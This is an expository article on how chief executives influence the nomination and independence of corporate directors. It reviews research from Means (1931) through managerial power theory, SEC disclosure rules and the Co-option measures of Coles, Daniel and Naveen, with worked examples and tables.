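# Executive influence over the selection and independence of company directors

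## Why managers came to influence the boards that oversee them

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing its top managers. The board hires the chief executive, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. The textbook chapter *The Board of Directors* also lists setting the company's policy and direction among the board's legal tasks. Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting with one vote for each share, but executives have often helped decide which candidates shareholders get to vote on. Most of the research on how executives gained this influence concerns the United States, where large companies have tended to have many small shareholders and no dominant one.

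### An election with one candidate per seat

Shareholders rarely go to the annual meeting and instead vote by proxy, authorizing someone else to cast their votes. The company pays to send out the proxy materials, which include management's slate, the list of candidates that the sitting board proposes. In an ordinary year the slate has as many names as there are seats, so shareholders can support a nominee or withhold support, but have nobody else to vote for.

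Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, uses plurality voting by default, so the candidates with the most votes win, however few votes that is. If ten candidates run for ten seats, each needs only one vote. Many large companies have switched to a majority standard, under which a nominee who fails to win more than half the votes cast must offer to resign. But the board usually decides whether to accept the resignation, and it usually fills the empty seat.

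The real choice of directors happens before the election, when someone draws up the list of candidates. At most listed companies today, a nominating committee made up of directors proposes that list. Strine (2010), then a judge on Delaware's business court, treated the board election as the ultimate means of holding directors to account, which gives shareholders a legitimate interest in whether it is fair and competitive. Shareholders who dislike the proposed candidates can pay for a proxy contest, in which they ask others to vote for rival candidates, but such contests are rare.

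### Scattered owners and the proxy committee

The classic account of how managers came to choose board candidates begins with the number of shareholders. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) defined control as the actual power to select the board of directors, or a majority of it. He then asked who held that power when the largest shareholder owned almost none of the company.

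Means's extreme case was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder, a provident and loan association for the railroad's employees, held 0.34% of the stock. The twenty largest holders together had 2.7%, and no director or officer had even 0.1%. A stockholder in such a company could decline to vote, attend and cast a vote that had almost no effect, or sign a proxy giving the vote to a committee. Existing management appointed that committee, and the committee elected the directors, so management could "virtually dictate their own successors". The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope appoints the cardinals who elect his successor.

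Means called this management control and tried to measure how common it was. Among the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929, he put 44% under management control, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Owners with half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies, with 6% of the wealth. He acknowledged that his count was rough. He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies, and he drew the line between control by a large minority owner and control by management at about 20% of the stock. Still, he knew of no holder above 5% at any company he classed as management-controlled.

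The next year Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which made the separation of ownership and control the standard account of the large American company. According to Mizruchi (2004), Berle and Means thought that managers accountable to neither stockholders nor the public threatened democracy, while the social scientists who later drew on their work viewed such managers far more favorably. The account never fitted every company. Cheffins and Bank find American ownership patterns far from uniform, but they still consider the separation of ownership and control a reasonable point of reference.

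Management control was not absolute. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, and would not let Rockefeller use the company's proxy machinery at the next election of directors, in early 1929. Rockefeller had to write to the stockholders himself, at considerable expense, and won with 59% of all the votes outstanding. Means wondered whether a man with less money and a less famous name could have won with the same stake. Managers could also defend themselves with a voting trust, in which trustees vote everyone's shares. Those running Baltimore's gas and electric company set one up when they felt threatened by a growing minority owner. They broke up the minority and dissolved the trust within a year.

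Means used "management" loosely, sometimes for the directors and sometimes for the executives as well. His evidence shows that shareholders were not choosing the directors at companies like the Pennsylvania, but it does not show that the chief executive was choosing them. A board, then or now, could in principle pick its own successors and still supervise the chief executive closely.

### What Mace found, and the turn to monitoring

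Complaints about idle boards go back at least to the same period, as in Douglas (1934), *Directors Who Do Not Direct*. Myles Mace of Harvard Business School later interviewed executives and directors about what boards actually did. In *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971), he reported that company presidents generally chose the directors and largely determined the board's role. Directors gave advice, but it very rarely reversed a management decision. They did not ask searching questions, and executives knew from experience that they wouldn't. Henke (1986), *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning*, reports from Mace's study that the typical board did not help to set objectives, strategies and policies either.

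Interviews are a weak source here because board members do not always describe accurately what their boards do. When Henke studied the boards of more than 225 American firms, most of the chairmen told him that their boards took no part in strategic planning, but he found that in practice the boards did.

The boards' make-up supports Mace, though. In a group of 81 mostly large American firms that survived from 1935 to 2000, the companies' own executives and other insiders held about half the seats in 1950. An executive on the board had to contradict his own boss to oversee him. The outsiders often included the company's banker or lawyer, who might lose fees by opposing him. These boards more or less served the purpose executives of the time had in mind. They wanted a sounding board, and a chief executive who wants advice will naturally pick people he trusts.

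Two scandals discredited that arrangement. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad, the successor to Means's Pennsylvania, went bankrupt. Its directors had approved more than $100 million in dividends over the previous two years while its debts mounted. Then the Watergate investigations uncovered illegal campaign contributions and probable bribes to foreign officials. About 400 companies voluntarily disclosed such payments. Senior executives had often known about them, but the outside directors had not.

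In *Board 3.0*, Gilson and Gordon credit a 1976 book by the law professor Melvin Eisenberg with framing the monitoring board as the alternative to the older board, whose main job was to advise executives. A monitoring board's main job is to judge them, so it needs directors without ties to management. Companies changed their boards accordingly, and independent directors' share of the seats at large American companies rose from about 20% in 1950 to about 75% in 2005. "Independent" here roughly means having neither a job at the company nor a significant business tie to it, though the studies behind the two figures defined it somewhat differently.

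Executives accepted much of this, but not all of it. The Business Roundtable, the lobby of American chief executives, endorsed the monitoring board in 1978 and suggested that outside directors make up a majority of the nominating committee. It was unenthusiastic about letting shareholders put their own nominees in the company's proxy statement. Managers thus made concessions about who sat on the board but kept control of the ballot. During the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, many of them went further and championed independent boards because such boards seemed to offer some protection against unwanted bids.

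Accounts differ on how much all this changed. Lorsch (2013), in *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms*, recalls that he and Elizabeth MacIver found in 1989 that boards still behaved more like pawns than like the potentates the law intended. By 2001 he thought that many were trying to live up to their legal role. Gilson and Gordon are more pessimistic. They see boards of talented people repeatedly failing to monitor, and they attribute this to companies having grown too large and complex for this kind of board to follow, rather than to capture by management. Passivity is therefore hard to read as a sign of executive influence, because a board that can't keep up may look much the same from outside as one that management controls.

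### Managerial power theory

By the early 2000s, most directors of large American companies were formally independent, yet executive pay had climbed steeply. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk, Jesse Fried and David Walker took pay, where the interests of executives and companies clearly conflict, as their test case in a 2002 article, *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation*. Managerial power theory is the view that executives influence the boards that set their pay and judge their work, so the two sides don't bargain at arm's length, each getting the best deal it can, as economists had mostly assumed. Bebchuk and Fried developed the argument in a book two years later.

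A board seat brings money, prestige and useful contacts, so directors generally want to keep it. To do so, they must be nominated again, and a chief executive with influence over nominations can help or hinder them. Directors therefore have a reason to please the chief executive even if no one threatens them. The chief executive can also do them favors, such as supporting higher fees for them or sending business to their firms. Directors lose little of their own money by overpaying the chief executive. One who owns 0.005% of the company's stock loses $500 on a $10 million overpayment.

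Social pressures also give managers influence over directors. Directors work with the chief executive as colleagues, and many of them are or were chief executives themselves. In *Pay without Performance: Overview of the Issues* (2005), Bebchuk and Fried argue that most people will go along with an arrangement that benefits a colleague if it is conventional enough to justify to themselves. They do not accuse directors of unusually low morals, and they argue that if every director and executive were replaced, the newcomers would by and large act as their predecessors did.

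Under this theory, outrage keeps pay from rising without limit. If an arrangement looks bad enough to outsiders, directors and executives face embarrassment and damage to their reputations, and shareholders become more willing to back a challenger. In *Is U.S. CEO Compensation Inefficient Pay Without Performance?*, Core, Guay and Thomas (2005), who dispute the theory, describe outrage as the only constraint it allows, and one that limits pay only in extreme cases.

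Bebchuk and Fried argue that because outrage depends on what people can see, executives gain from pay that outsiders find hard to add up. They call this camouflage, and their main example is retirement benefits. Companies left most of the value of executive pensions out of the summary pay table they published each year, so the standard research data sets missed it too. The American securities regulator added growth in pension value to the table in 2006. A pension promise can cost shareholders as much as salary while attracting far less attention. It is difficult to see why boards that were bargaining hard for shareholders would prefer a form of pay that shareholders couldn't value.

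Public companies paid their top five executives a total of $351 billion between 1993 and 2003, in 2002 dollars. This pay rose from 5% of corporate earnings in 1993–1995 to 9.8% in 2001–2003, but earnings also slumped early in the new decade, which would have raised the ratio even if pay had not changed. These figures don't directly measure how much of the pay was excessive.

Bebchuk and Fried argue in *Pay Without Performance* that directors should depend on shareholders for their seats. Making directors independent of executives is not enough, they say, because such directors may still not be accountable to anyone else.

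### The case that boards bargain well enough

In a review of Bebchuk and Fried's book, Weisbach (2006) describes the standard view that the book attacks, which is that executives negotiate contracts that motivate them to maximize shareholders' welfare. Defenders of that view had evidence against the claim that captured boards cause high pay. Kevin Murphy, an economist who studies executive pay, pointed out in 2002 that pay had soared in the 1990s just as boards were becoming more independent, the opposite of what one would expect if the claim were true. He also noted that companies pay chief executives hired from outside more than those promoted from within, although outsiders have had no chance to win over the board.

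In 2008, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier offered a different explanation for rising executive pay. A slightly better manager is worth more to a bigger company, so competition for talent should raise pay as companies grow. In their model, the sixfold growth in the market value of large American companies between 1980 and 2003 accounts for a sixfold rise in chief executives' pay. Alex Edmans and Gabaix surveyed work of this kind in *Is CEO Pay Really Inefficient?* (2009) and argued that many practices critics see as abuse can also arise in an efficient contract. Bengt Holmström questioned whether arm's-length bargaining is the right standard for judging pay, since a board relies on the chief executive for information and hard bargaining could damage the trust this requires.

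In 1998, Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach modeled board membership as the outcome of a negotiation with the chief executive. In their model, a chief executive with a good record is hard to replace and can use that leverage to get friendlier directors as well as more money. Boards therefore become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, even if no one deceives the shareholders.

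In response to Murphy, Bebchuk and Fried suggest that a rising stock market in the 1990s reduced outrage over executive pay, and that directors have little reason to bargain hard with a recruit who will soon be their colleague. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, since it is now consistent with high pay for newcomers as well as for entrenched insiders. Neither reply explains why pay tracks company size so closely.

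The efficient bargaining view has the most trouble explaining camouflage, but it also has trouble explaining pay for luck. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that chief executives were rewarded for gains they did not cause, such as those from a jump in the oil price, and that this happened less where a large shareholder sat on the board. The difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding luck is good for shareholders. David Yermack had found in 1997 that companies tended to grant stock options to chief executives shortly before good news. Economists working within the bargaining view have often explained findings like these after the fact, which gives the view some support, but less than predicting them would have.

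More recent evidence challenges both views. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2021), in *CEO Compensation*, surveyed directors and investors, and 67% of the directors said they would sacrifice shareholder value to avoid controversy over pay, which is inconsistent with efficient bargaining. But the controversy pushed pay down and made contracts more alike, and the directors named shareholders as the main source of the pressure. Outrage therefore does restrain boards, as Bebchuk and Fried thought, though apparently in ordinary cases as well as extreme ones. The directors' answers should be discounted somewhat, because directors have good reason to tell researchers that investors keep the board frugal.

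Both camps accept that chief executives influence who joins the board, and Hermalin and Weisbach build their model on that assumption. The camps disagree about whether this influence harms shareholders, so their dispute matters less for assessing a board's independence than its intensity might suggest.

### When a few institutions hold the stock

The typical share of a large American company no longer belongs, as it did in Berle and Means's account, to a private individual who owns a few hundred shares. By 1980 institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds held more than 40% of the value of the American stock market, and they now hold most of it. The largest are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which mainly run index funds. These funds buy every company in a market index without trying to pick winners. Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019)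 that the three firms together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, a share at which Means would have classed a single owner as in control.

But they are three separate firms, and each has little reason to act as a controlling owner would. If one of them spent heavily on replacing a weak board and the company's value rose, it would keep only a small part of the gain, because it earns a small percentage fee on the assets it manages. Rival funds holding the same stock would gain as much without spending anything. It is cheaper for each firm to talk to boards, vote against the occasional nominee and leave the nominating to others. Cheffins, in *Corporate Governance since the Managerial Capitalism Era*, therefore still thinks it unlikely that any one investor can keep executives in line at a company without a dominant shareholder. He put a question mark after "Fall" in the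 title of a later article, *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, and that doubt seems justified.

Unlike the stockholder Means described, a large institution can affect the result of a board election by voting. It can embarrass a nominee, and when a proxy contest does happen, institutions usually decide it. In an ordinary year, however, they still vote on a slate that has already been chosen.

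### Choosing directors and influencing them afterwards

A chief executive can influence both who joins the board and how sitting directors behave, but evidence of one kind of influence is not evidence of the other. To influence selection, a chief executive may suggest names to the nominating committee, interview candidates, or let it be known that a certain person would be difficult to work with. The chief executive can also influence sitting directors, whoever chose them, because he or she controls much of the information they receive, can make their time on the board pleasant or unpleasant, and may have a say in whether they are renominated.

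Executives can influence who joins the board without influencing how those directors later judge management, and the reverse is also possible. A director whom the chief executive recruited personally may turn out to be stubborn, while one found by a search firm without management's help may, after five years of briefings and dinners, be unable to imagine anyone else running the company. The presidents Mace described had both kinds of influence, which is partly why his account is so bleak. Reforms since the 1970s have mostly addressed selection, through nominating committees and rules about directors' ties to the company.

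Records of who proposed each director help show how much influence the chief executive had over selection, as does the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Researchers have linked a higher share to higher pay and greater job security for chief executives. To judge how a particular director behaves, one also has to look at what the board did when its judgment conflicted with the chief executive's interests, and what happened to any director who objected.

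## Tracing how each director was chosen

Someone usually suggests a prospective director months before shareholders see the name. The nominating committee, or a search firm working for it, checks the person's background and availability. Committee members interview the candidate, and the chief executive often does too. The committee then recommends the candidate to the full board, which puts the name on management's slate or, between annual meetings, appoints the person and asks shareholders to vote later. If the chief executive privately objects after an interview, the candidacy can end there, and the slate will not show that the person was considered.

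| Question | Public record | Internal record |
|---|---|---|
| Who first suggested the name? | Type of recommender, in the proxy statement for the director's first election | Earliest email, list or minute with the name on it |
| Who hired the search firm? | What the firm did, if the company paid it | Engagement letter, invoices, the firm's other work for the company |
| Who interviewed the candidate? | Usually nothing | Calendars and interview notes |
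| Who could veto the candidate? | Committee charter, which covers formal powers only | Successive shortlists, with the reasons for each dropped name |

Outsiders seldom see the internal records, so most people have to start with the proxy statement. Delaware law does, however, let a shareholder with a proper purpose demand the minutes of board and committee meetings.

### What companies must disclose

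Since 2004, American companies have had to disclose who recommended each new nominee for director. *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires a company to state whether the recommendation came from a shareholder, a non-management director, the chief executive, another executive officer, a search firm, or another source, which it must specify. A company that pays someone to find or evaluate candidates must also disclose what that party did, but need not disclose its name or fee.

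The requirement does not cover the company's own executives or directors standing for re-election, so companies normally disclose the source only once. For a director who has served for twelve years, a researcher has to find a proxy statement about twelve years old. On boards that put only a third of their seats to a vote each year, the disclosure may appear as late as three years after the director joined.

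The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, first proposed that companies identify the specific source of each nominee. Business groups and lawyers objected that this could have a "chilling effect on the search process". They also feared that shareholders would think a candidate unqualified merely because the chief executive had suggested them. The SEC (2003) instead asked companies to disclose only the category of each source, but told them to include anyone who caused a recommendation. If a chief executive asks a search firm to evaluate someone and the firm then recommends that person, the company should list both as sources.

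Companies must describe the committee's general process, but they do not have to disclose who interviewed a particular candidate or whether anyone objected. They also do not have to identify the candidates the committee rejected, except in some cases where a shareholder with more than 5% of the stock recommended the candidate.

In practice, most companies omit even the category. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) covers 20,746 independent directors who joined American listed companies between 2010 and 2019. Proxy statements disclosed the source for only 5,590 of them, or 27%, and 59% of the companies never disclosed it for any of their new independent directors. In a sample from 2004, the rule's first year, the disclosure rate was 40%, so compliance has got worse. The SEC sent only about a dozen letters on the subject during the decade studied, and a company that receives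 one only has to supply the missing information.

A missing source means little at a small company. Small companies were more likely never to disclose sources, probably because their overstretched lawyers missed the rule. An omission is more informative when a company gives the source for some directors and not for others. Within a given company, the source was 5.7 percentage points more likely to be missing when the new director had previously shared an employer with the chief executive or another executive. The difference is modest, since these companies omitted the source for 57% of their new directors, but it suggests that some of them withhold the source when it would look bad.

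The wording of a proxy statement also affects whether shareholders can tell who first proposed a director. PayPal told shareholders in 2019 that an executive officer had first identified Ms. Messemer as a candidate. For about 1,500 directors, Ferri and colleagues found only a statement that the nominating committee had recommended the person to the board. They counted the source as undisclosed because the committee recommends nearly every nominee, and the same reasoning applies to anyone reading a proxy statement.

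Companies may soon be able to disclose less. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has raised the idea of letting them omit required disclosures that are not material to investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The Business Roundtable argued in 2003 that the source of a nominee was immaterial, so some companies would probably use such an exemption to leave it out.

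### When the chief executive took part openly

Until the early 2000s, American companies differed openly in whether the chief executive had a formal part in nominations, so researchers could compare them. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee, or if the company had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" outsiders, who do not work for the company but have a conflict of interest. The stock-price reaction to the appointment of an independent director was also significantly lower at these companies than at others.

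The price result is the more informative of the two, because it compares only directors whom the researchers classed as independent. Investors apparently expected less of these directors when the chief executive had helped choose them. But companies that let the chief executive pick directors may differ in other ways that limit what a new director can achieve, so the result is not proof. The measure also misses informal influence. A chief executive who stayed off the committee but phoned its chairman to suggest names would count as uninvolved, and such errors probably make the measured differences smaller than the real ones.

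### Independent committees and the influence that remains

Shivdasani and Yermack noticed that companies had recently begun to exclude chief executives from selecting directors. The stock exchanges made this a general requirement after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, following a series of accounting scandals. The New York Stock Exchange requires a nominating committee made up entirely of directors who meet the exchange's definition of independence. It also expects the committee's charter to grant sole authority to hire and dismiss director search firms. Nasdaq lets companies do without a committee if a majority of their independent directors select or recommend the nominees in a vote among themselves. Controlled companies, in which one person or group holds most of the votes, may opt out of both exchanges' nomination rules.

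Neither exchange bars the chief executive from suggesting names, meeting candidates or giving the committee an opinion of them. At Hewlett-Packard, the nominating committee let the newly appointed chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join an ad hoc group that looked for new directors. The group chose four people with professional ties to him, and in 2011 investors heavily criticized the board for this.

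Executtrives still commonly influence the choice of directors. Among the 5,590 directors whose source Ferri and colleagues could identify, search firms had recommended 42%, independent directors 29%, chief executives 15% and other executives 5%, with some directors having more than one source. Most of the others had joined under an agreement with a shareholder or through a merger or spin-off. Executives had recommended roughly one director in five, but the true share is probably higher, because companies have more reason to publicize a search firm's recommendation than a chief executive's.

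Executives' candidates were more common where the chief executive was powerful. The chief executive also chaired the board in 53% of cases involving executives' candidates, compared with 40–42% for the candidates of search firms and independent directors. Ferri and colleagues also report that, among candidates who had previously worked at the same company as someone on the board, 84% of executives' candidates had such a tie to management, compared with 49% of independent directors' candidates.

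That comparison makes the difference look larger than it is, because independent directors' candidates were more likely to have a tie to somebody on the board, 42% against 30%. When the figures are multiplied through, about 25% of all executives' candidates had a past working tie to management, compared with 21% of independent directors' candidates and 18% of search firms'. These gaps are small, but they might be wider if the data covered friendships.

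Later votes are better evidence of a difference. In at least one re-election after joining, 20% of executives' candidates had more than a fifth of the votes go against them, compared with 14% of independent directors' candidates and 8% of search firms'. The three groups had drawn almost identical opposition on boards where they had served earlier, so chief executives do not seem to be simply choosing people with a record of siding with management. Ferri and colleagues infer that the way directors reach a board affects how they behave on it, perhaps because they feel grateful. Shareholders may also have been voting against companies with powerful chief executives rather than against particular directors. Search firms' recruits still drew less opposition than the other two groups after the researchers adjusted for differences between the companies.

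### What a search firm adds

Search firms seem to widen the pool of candidates. In the same study, 62% of their recruits had been senior executives of public companies, compared with 35–38% of the candidates from the other two sources. Their recruits were also less likely to be first-time directors. But 82% of them had worked with someone on the board or shared a contact with one of its members.

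Stock prices rose by about 0.19% over the three days around the announcement of a search firm's recruit, and showed no significant reaction to other new directors. After Ferri and colleagues adjusted for company characteristics, the reaction to search firms' recruits was significantly better than the reaction to independent directors' candidates only among first-time directors. Companies do not disclose how they found a new director when they announce the appointment, so this test captures what investors thought of the person, while Shivdasani and Yermack's result may also reflect what investors thought of the process.

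Chief executives may still influence the choice of a director when the company uses a search firm. These firms recruit executives as well as directors, and they want repeat business from their clients. About a quarter of the directors they recruited already had a direct working tie to someone on the board, and in 70% of those cases the tie was to management. Companies named both the chief executive and a search firm as sources for only 20 of the 5,590 directors, so either chief executives rarely pass names to search firms or companies rarely admit it when they do.

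### How success can buy a friendlier board

Independent directors who control nominations may still give a chief executive the board he or she wants. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously chosen boards of directors and their monitoring of the CEO*, explain this as the result of a bargain. In their model, nobody knows at first how able the chief executive is, so the board starts with an estimate and revises it as results come in. Good results raise the estimate, but not one for one, because some of them may be luck.

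The board then compares the chief executive with the successor it could expect to find, and replaces the chief executive if the successor looks better. A chief executive who looks better than the likely successor can use that advantage to negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacant board seats. The chief executive wants directors who are less independent, because they will monitor less closely and are less likely to discover a reason for dismissal.

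This concession costs the board little after a run of success. Monitoring is useful in the model because it may reveal that the company should replace its chief executive, and that is an unlikely discovery about someone with an excellent record. Let *m* be the amount by which the board expects the incumbent to outperform a successor each year, and let σ be the typical change in that estimate after a closer look. If the possible changes follow a normal distribution, the closer look is worth

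σφ(*m*/σ) − *m*Φ(−*m*/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose σ is $10 million. A closer look is worth about $4 million a year when the incumbent seems no better than a successor. It is worth about $830,000 when the incumbent seems $10 million better, and only about $85,000 at $20 million. The board would give up very little by looking less closely at such a person, and it would lose a great deal if the person left.

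When a company performs poorly, bargaining power shifts from the chief executive to the board. The chief executive becomes easier to replace, monitoring becomes more valuable, and the board can insist on more independent directors.

A friendly board may therefore result from a company's earlier success, even if it can also cause later failure. A comparison of companies at a single date might show better records at those with friendly boards, even if the friendliness had contributed nothing. To separate the causes of a friendly board from its effects, researchers need to know how the company was doing before and after each director arrived.

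The bargain can still go wrong because the board judges a chief executive's ability by results, so one who has merely been lucky gains as much leverage as an able one. Directors recruited in good years also tend to keep their seats when results worsen, which is when the company most needs the scrutiny its board gave up. Directors who own little stock lose little money if the bargain hurts the company, so their agreement to it does not show that it was good for shareholders.

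### Telling advice from control

Chief executives have legitimate reasons to take part in recruiting directors. They know what skills the company is likely to need, and they can often persuade busy people to join. Few good candidates would accept a seat without meeting the person they would oversee. Managers may also confide less in a director they find impossible to work with.

Ferri and colleagues found little support for one version of this case, that chief executives' contacts bring in unusually strong directors. Executives' candidates had no more executive experience than independent directors' candidates. Among those who had served on boards before, 10% of executives' candidates had been an independent chair or lead director, compared with 15% of independent directors' candidates.

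Some of their other evidence can be read more favorably to executives than they allow. About 34% of executives' candidates had neither worked with anyone on the board nor shared a contact with a director, compared with 25% of independent directors' candidates. The researchers suggest that these candidates may be loyal to the chief executive alone, but the pattern would be the same if chief executives were widening the search. Women made up only 24% of executives' candidates, compared with 30% of independent directors'. The researchers suggest that chief executives may be avoiding women because boards with more women monitor harder. But the share was 40% where the chief executive was a woman. The sample is small, but that looks more like people recommending others they know than like an attempt to avoid monitoring.

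The study covers only candidates who won a seat, but an investigator with access to the committee's files can also see who lost, which is much better evidence. A chief executive is probably advising rather than controlling the choice if the committee wrote down what it needed before anyone proposed a name, compared several people, and sometimes rejected the chief executive's candidate. Control is more likely if the committee wrote its criteria to fit someone it already had in mind, or if candidates the chief executive disliked kept dropping out for no recorded reason. If the committee accepted everyone the chief executive proposed, that is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because a sensible chief executive will propose only people the committee is likely to approve.

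The timing of appointments also helps show where a chief executive's influence comes from. If Hermalin and Weisbach are right, that influence should shrink after poor results. When the chief executive's candidates keep joining the board through several bad years, a record of success cannot explain it.

A researcher using only public filings can usually sort directors into those whom executives recommended, those who came from another source, and those whose source the company never disclosed. The last group is often the largest, and some of its members may have reached the board with the chief executive's help.

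## Measuring how much of the board arrived under the current executive

Companies usually don't disclose who recommended a director, but they do publish when each director joined, so anyone can check whether that was before or after the chief executive took office. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) based a set of measures on this comparison in *Co-opted Boards*. Directors who were already on the board don't owe the chief executive their seats. The three reason that the chief executive has probably had some say over directors who joined later, and that those directors may feel some loyalty in return, even if they pass the formal tests of independence.

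### The measures on a ten-seat board

Co-opted directors are those who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Co-option is the number of co-opted directors divided by board size, so it runs from 0 to 1. Non-Co-opted Independence is the share of the board made up of independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office. Coles and colleagues count directors as independent if they are neither insiders nor gray directors.

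Suppose a board has ten members, including a chief executive who joined it on taking office five years ago. Five independent directors have joined since and have served 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 years. Three other independent directors have served 8, 9 and 11 years. The tenth director is an outsider with a business tie to the company who has served 15 years.

| Measure | Formula | This board | Average in the study |
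|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent directors ÷ all directors | 8/10 = 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Co-option | Co-opted directors ÷ all directors | 5/10 = 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Non-Co-opted Independence | Independent directors who predate the chief executive ÷ all directors | 3/10 = 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Tenure-weighted Co-option | Years served by co-opted directors ÷ years served by all directors | 12/60 = 0.2 | 0.31 |
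| Residual Co-option | Co-option − the level expected for the chief executive's tenure | Needs data on other boards | 0 |

(Coles and colleagues round the average for Non-Co-opted Independence to 0.35 in their introduction.)

This board is more independent than most by the conventional measure. If its three longest-serving independent directors now retire and the company replaces them with other independent directors, independence stays at 0.8, but Co-option rises to 0.8 and Non-Co-opted Independence falls to zero. Among the real boards in the study, average independence hardly changed over a chief executive's years in office, while Co-option rose steadily.

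Coles and colleagues include the chief executive's own seat in the size of the board but give no explicit rule for whether it counts as co-opted. Their definition covers directors who joined *after* the chief executive took office, which excludes a chief executive who joined the board that same day. The table follows that wording, but a ten-seat board could then never score above 0.9, although they describe the measure as running up to 1. Counting the seat would raise Co-option here to 0.6 and the tenure-weighted version to 17/60, or about 0.28. Non-Co-opted Independence would stay at 0.3, which is one reason to prefer it. Comparisons between companies should at least treat the seat the same way in each.

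Tenure-weighted Co-option gives directors more weight the longer they have served, on the assumption that co-opted directors gain influence and grow closer to the chief executive over time. It is low on this board because four long-serving directors account for 43 of the 60 years of combined service. But if working with someone for years makes it harder to challenge them, this could also affect directors who joined before the chief executive. The director who has served 11 years has worked with the chief executive for five years, while the newest recruit has done so for one.

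Residual Co-option deals with the fact that the basic measure rises with time in office. It equals

Co-option − (*a* + *b* × the chief executive's years in office),

where a regression across the whole sample supplies *a* and *b*. A positive value means that the board has turned over more than is usual for a chief executive of that tenure. The standard deviation falls from 0.32 for Co-option to 0.22 for the residual, which implies that tenure alone accounts for about half of the variation in Co-option.

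A data page at Temple University provides calculated Co-option scores for large American companies from 1996 to 2022, with co-opted independent directors listed separately. Non-Co-opted Independence is the percentage of the board made up of independent directors minus the percentage made up of co-opted independent directors.

### Dismissal, pay and investment

Coles and colleagues studied the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American listed companies, from 1996 to 2010. They mostly compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. They also controlled for conventional independence and the chief executive's tenure.

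They first tested whether Co-option weakens the link between a company's stock return and the dismissal of its chief executive. Their model was

log-odds of forced departure = α₁(Co-option × return) + α₂(return) + α₃(Co-option) + other terms,

where the return is the stock's return over the previous year minus the market's. They estimated α₂ at −2.15 and α₁ at 2.02, so the slope on returns is about −2.15 + 2.02 × Co-option. On a board with no co-opted directors, poor returns raise the odds of dismissal steeply. On a fully co-opted board the slope is about −0.13, and returns barely matter. In terms of probability, moving one standard deviation above the average Co-option cut the sensitivity of dismissal to returns by almost two-thirds.

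In the same regression, the estimate of α₃ was 3.82, which means that when a stock matched the market, one standard deviation more Co-option went with more than three times the odds of a forced departure. This is probably an artifact, because companies that never had such a departure drop out of the test and Co-option tends to be highest in the year a chief executive leaves. Still, although departures followed returns less closely where Co-option was high, that does not mean chief executives there were safer overall.

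A one-standard-deviation increase in Co-option was associated with about 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year, and a move from no co-opted directors to a fully co-opted board was associated with about 22% higher pay. These boards did not tie the chief executive's wealth more closely to the stock price, and on some versions of the measure the tie was weaker, so the higher pay does not look like fair compensation for risk.

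Capital spending was about 3% higher for each standard deviation increase in Co-option. That result disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences between industries instead of between companies, and they could not tell whether the extra spending hurt shareholders.

Conventional independence explained less, though more than the paper's introduction suggests. It had no significant link to dismissal and was not associated with lower pay. But companies with more independent directors invested slightly less and tied the chief executive's wealth less closely to the stock price.

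Coles and colleagues then split the co-opted directors into those who were independent and those who were not. A larger share of co-opted independent directors was associated with higher pay and a weaker link between returns and dismissal. The share of co-opted insiders and gray directors was not significantly associated with pay. The pay result therefore comes mainly from directors who meet the formal definition of independence, which is a problem for anyone who relies on that definition alone.

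Boards with more Non-Co-opted Independence showed the reverse pattern, with lower pay and a closer link between returns and dismissal. This result adds less than it seems to, because Non-Co-opted Independence equals total independence minus co-opted independence. Total independence stays roughly constant over a chief executive's tenure, so one measure mostly falls as the other rises. The pay estimates are similar in size and opposite in sign, at −0.21 for Non-Co-opted Independence and 0.26 for co-opted independence.

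### What the 2002 rules can show about causes

A successful chief executive may win both more money and friendlier directors, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, so these findings don't show that co-opted directors cause higher pay. To separate these explanations, Coles and colleagues needed a change in Co-option that was unrelated to the chief executive's record. They used the stock exchanges' requirement, proposed in 2002, that boards have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding directors, all of whom counted as co-opted.

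The researchers estimated the link between Co-option and each outcome in four groups: companies that already complied in 2001 and companies that did not, each before and after the reform. Because other reforms arrived at the same time, they used the change in the link at the compliant companies to estimate those reforms' effect. They then subtracted that effect from the link at the noncompliant companies after 2002 to estimate the causal effect.

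| Outcome | Ordinary estimate (*t* or *z*) | Estimate from the rule change (*t* or *z*) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker link between returns and dismissal | 2.00 (3.4) | 8.92 (1.7) |
| Pay, in logarithms | 0.23 (4.0) | 0.84 (3.3) |
| Chief executive's gain from a 1% stock rise, in $ thousands | −285 (−1.6) | 836 (1.2) |
| Capital spending as a share of assets | 0.006 (2.5) | 0.010 (1.0) |

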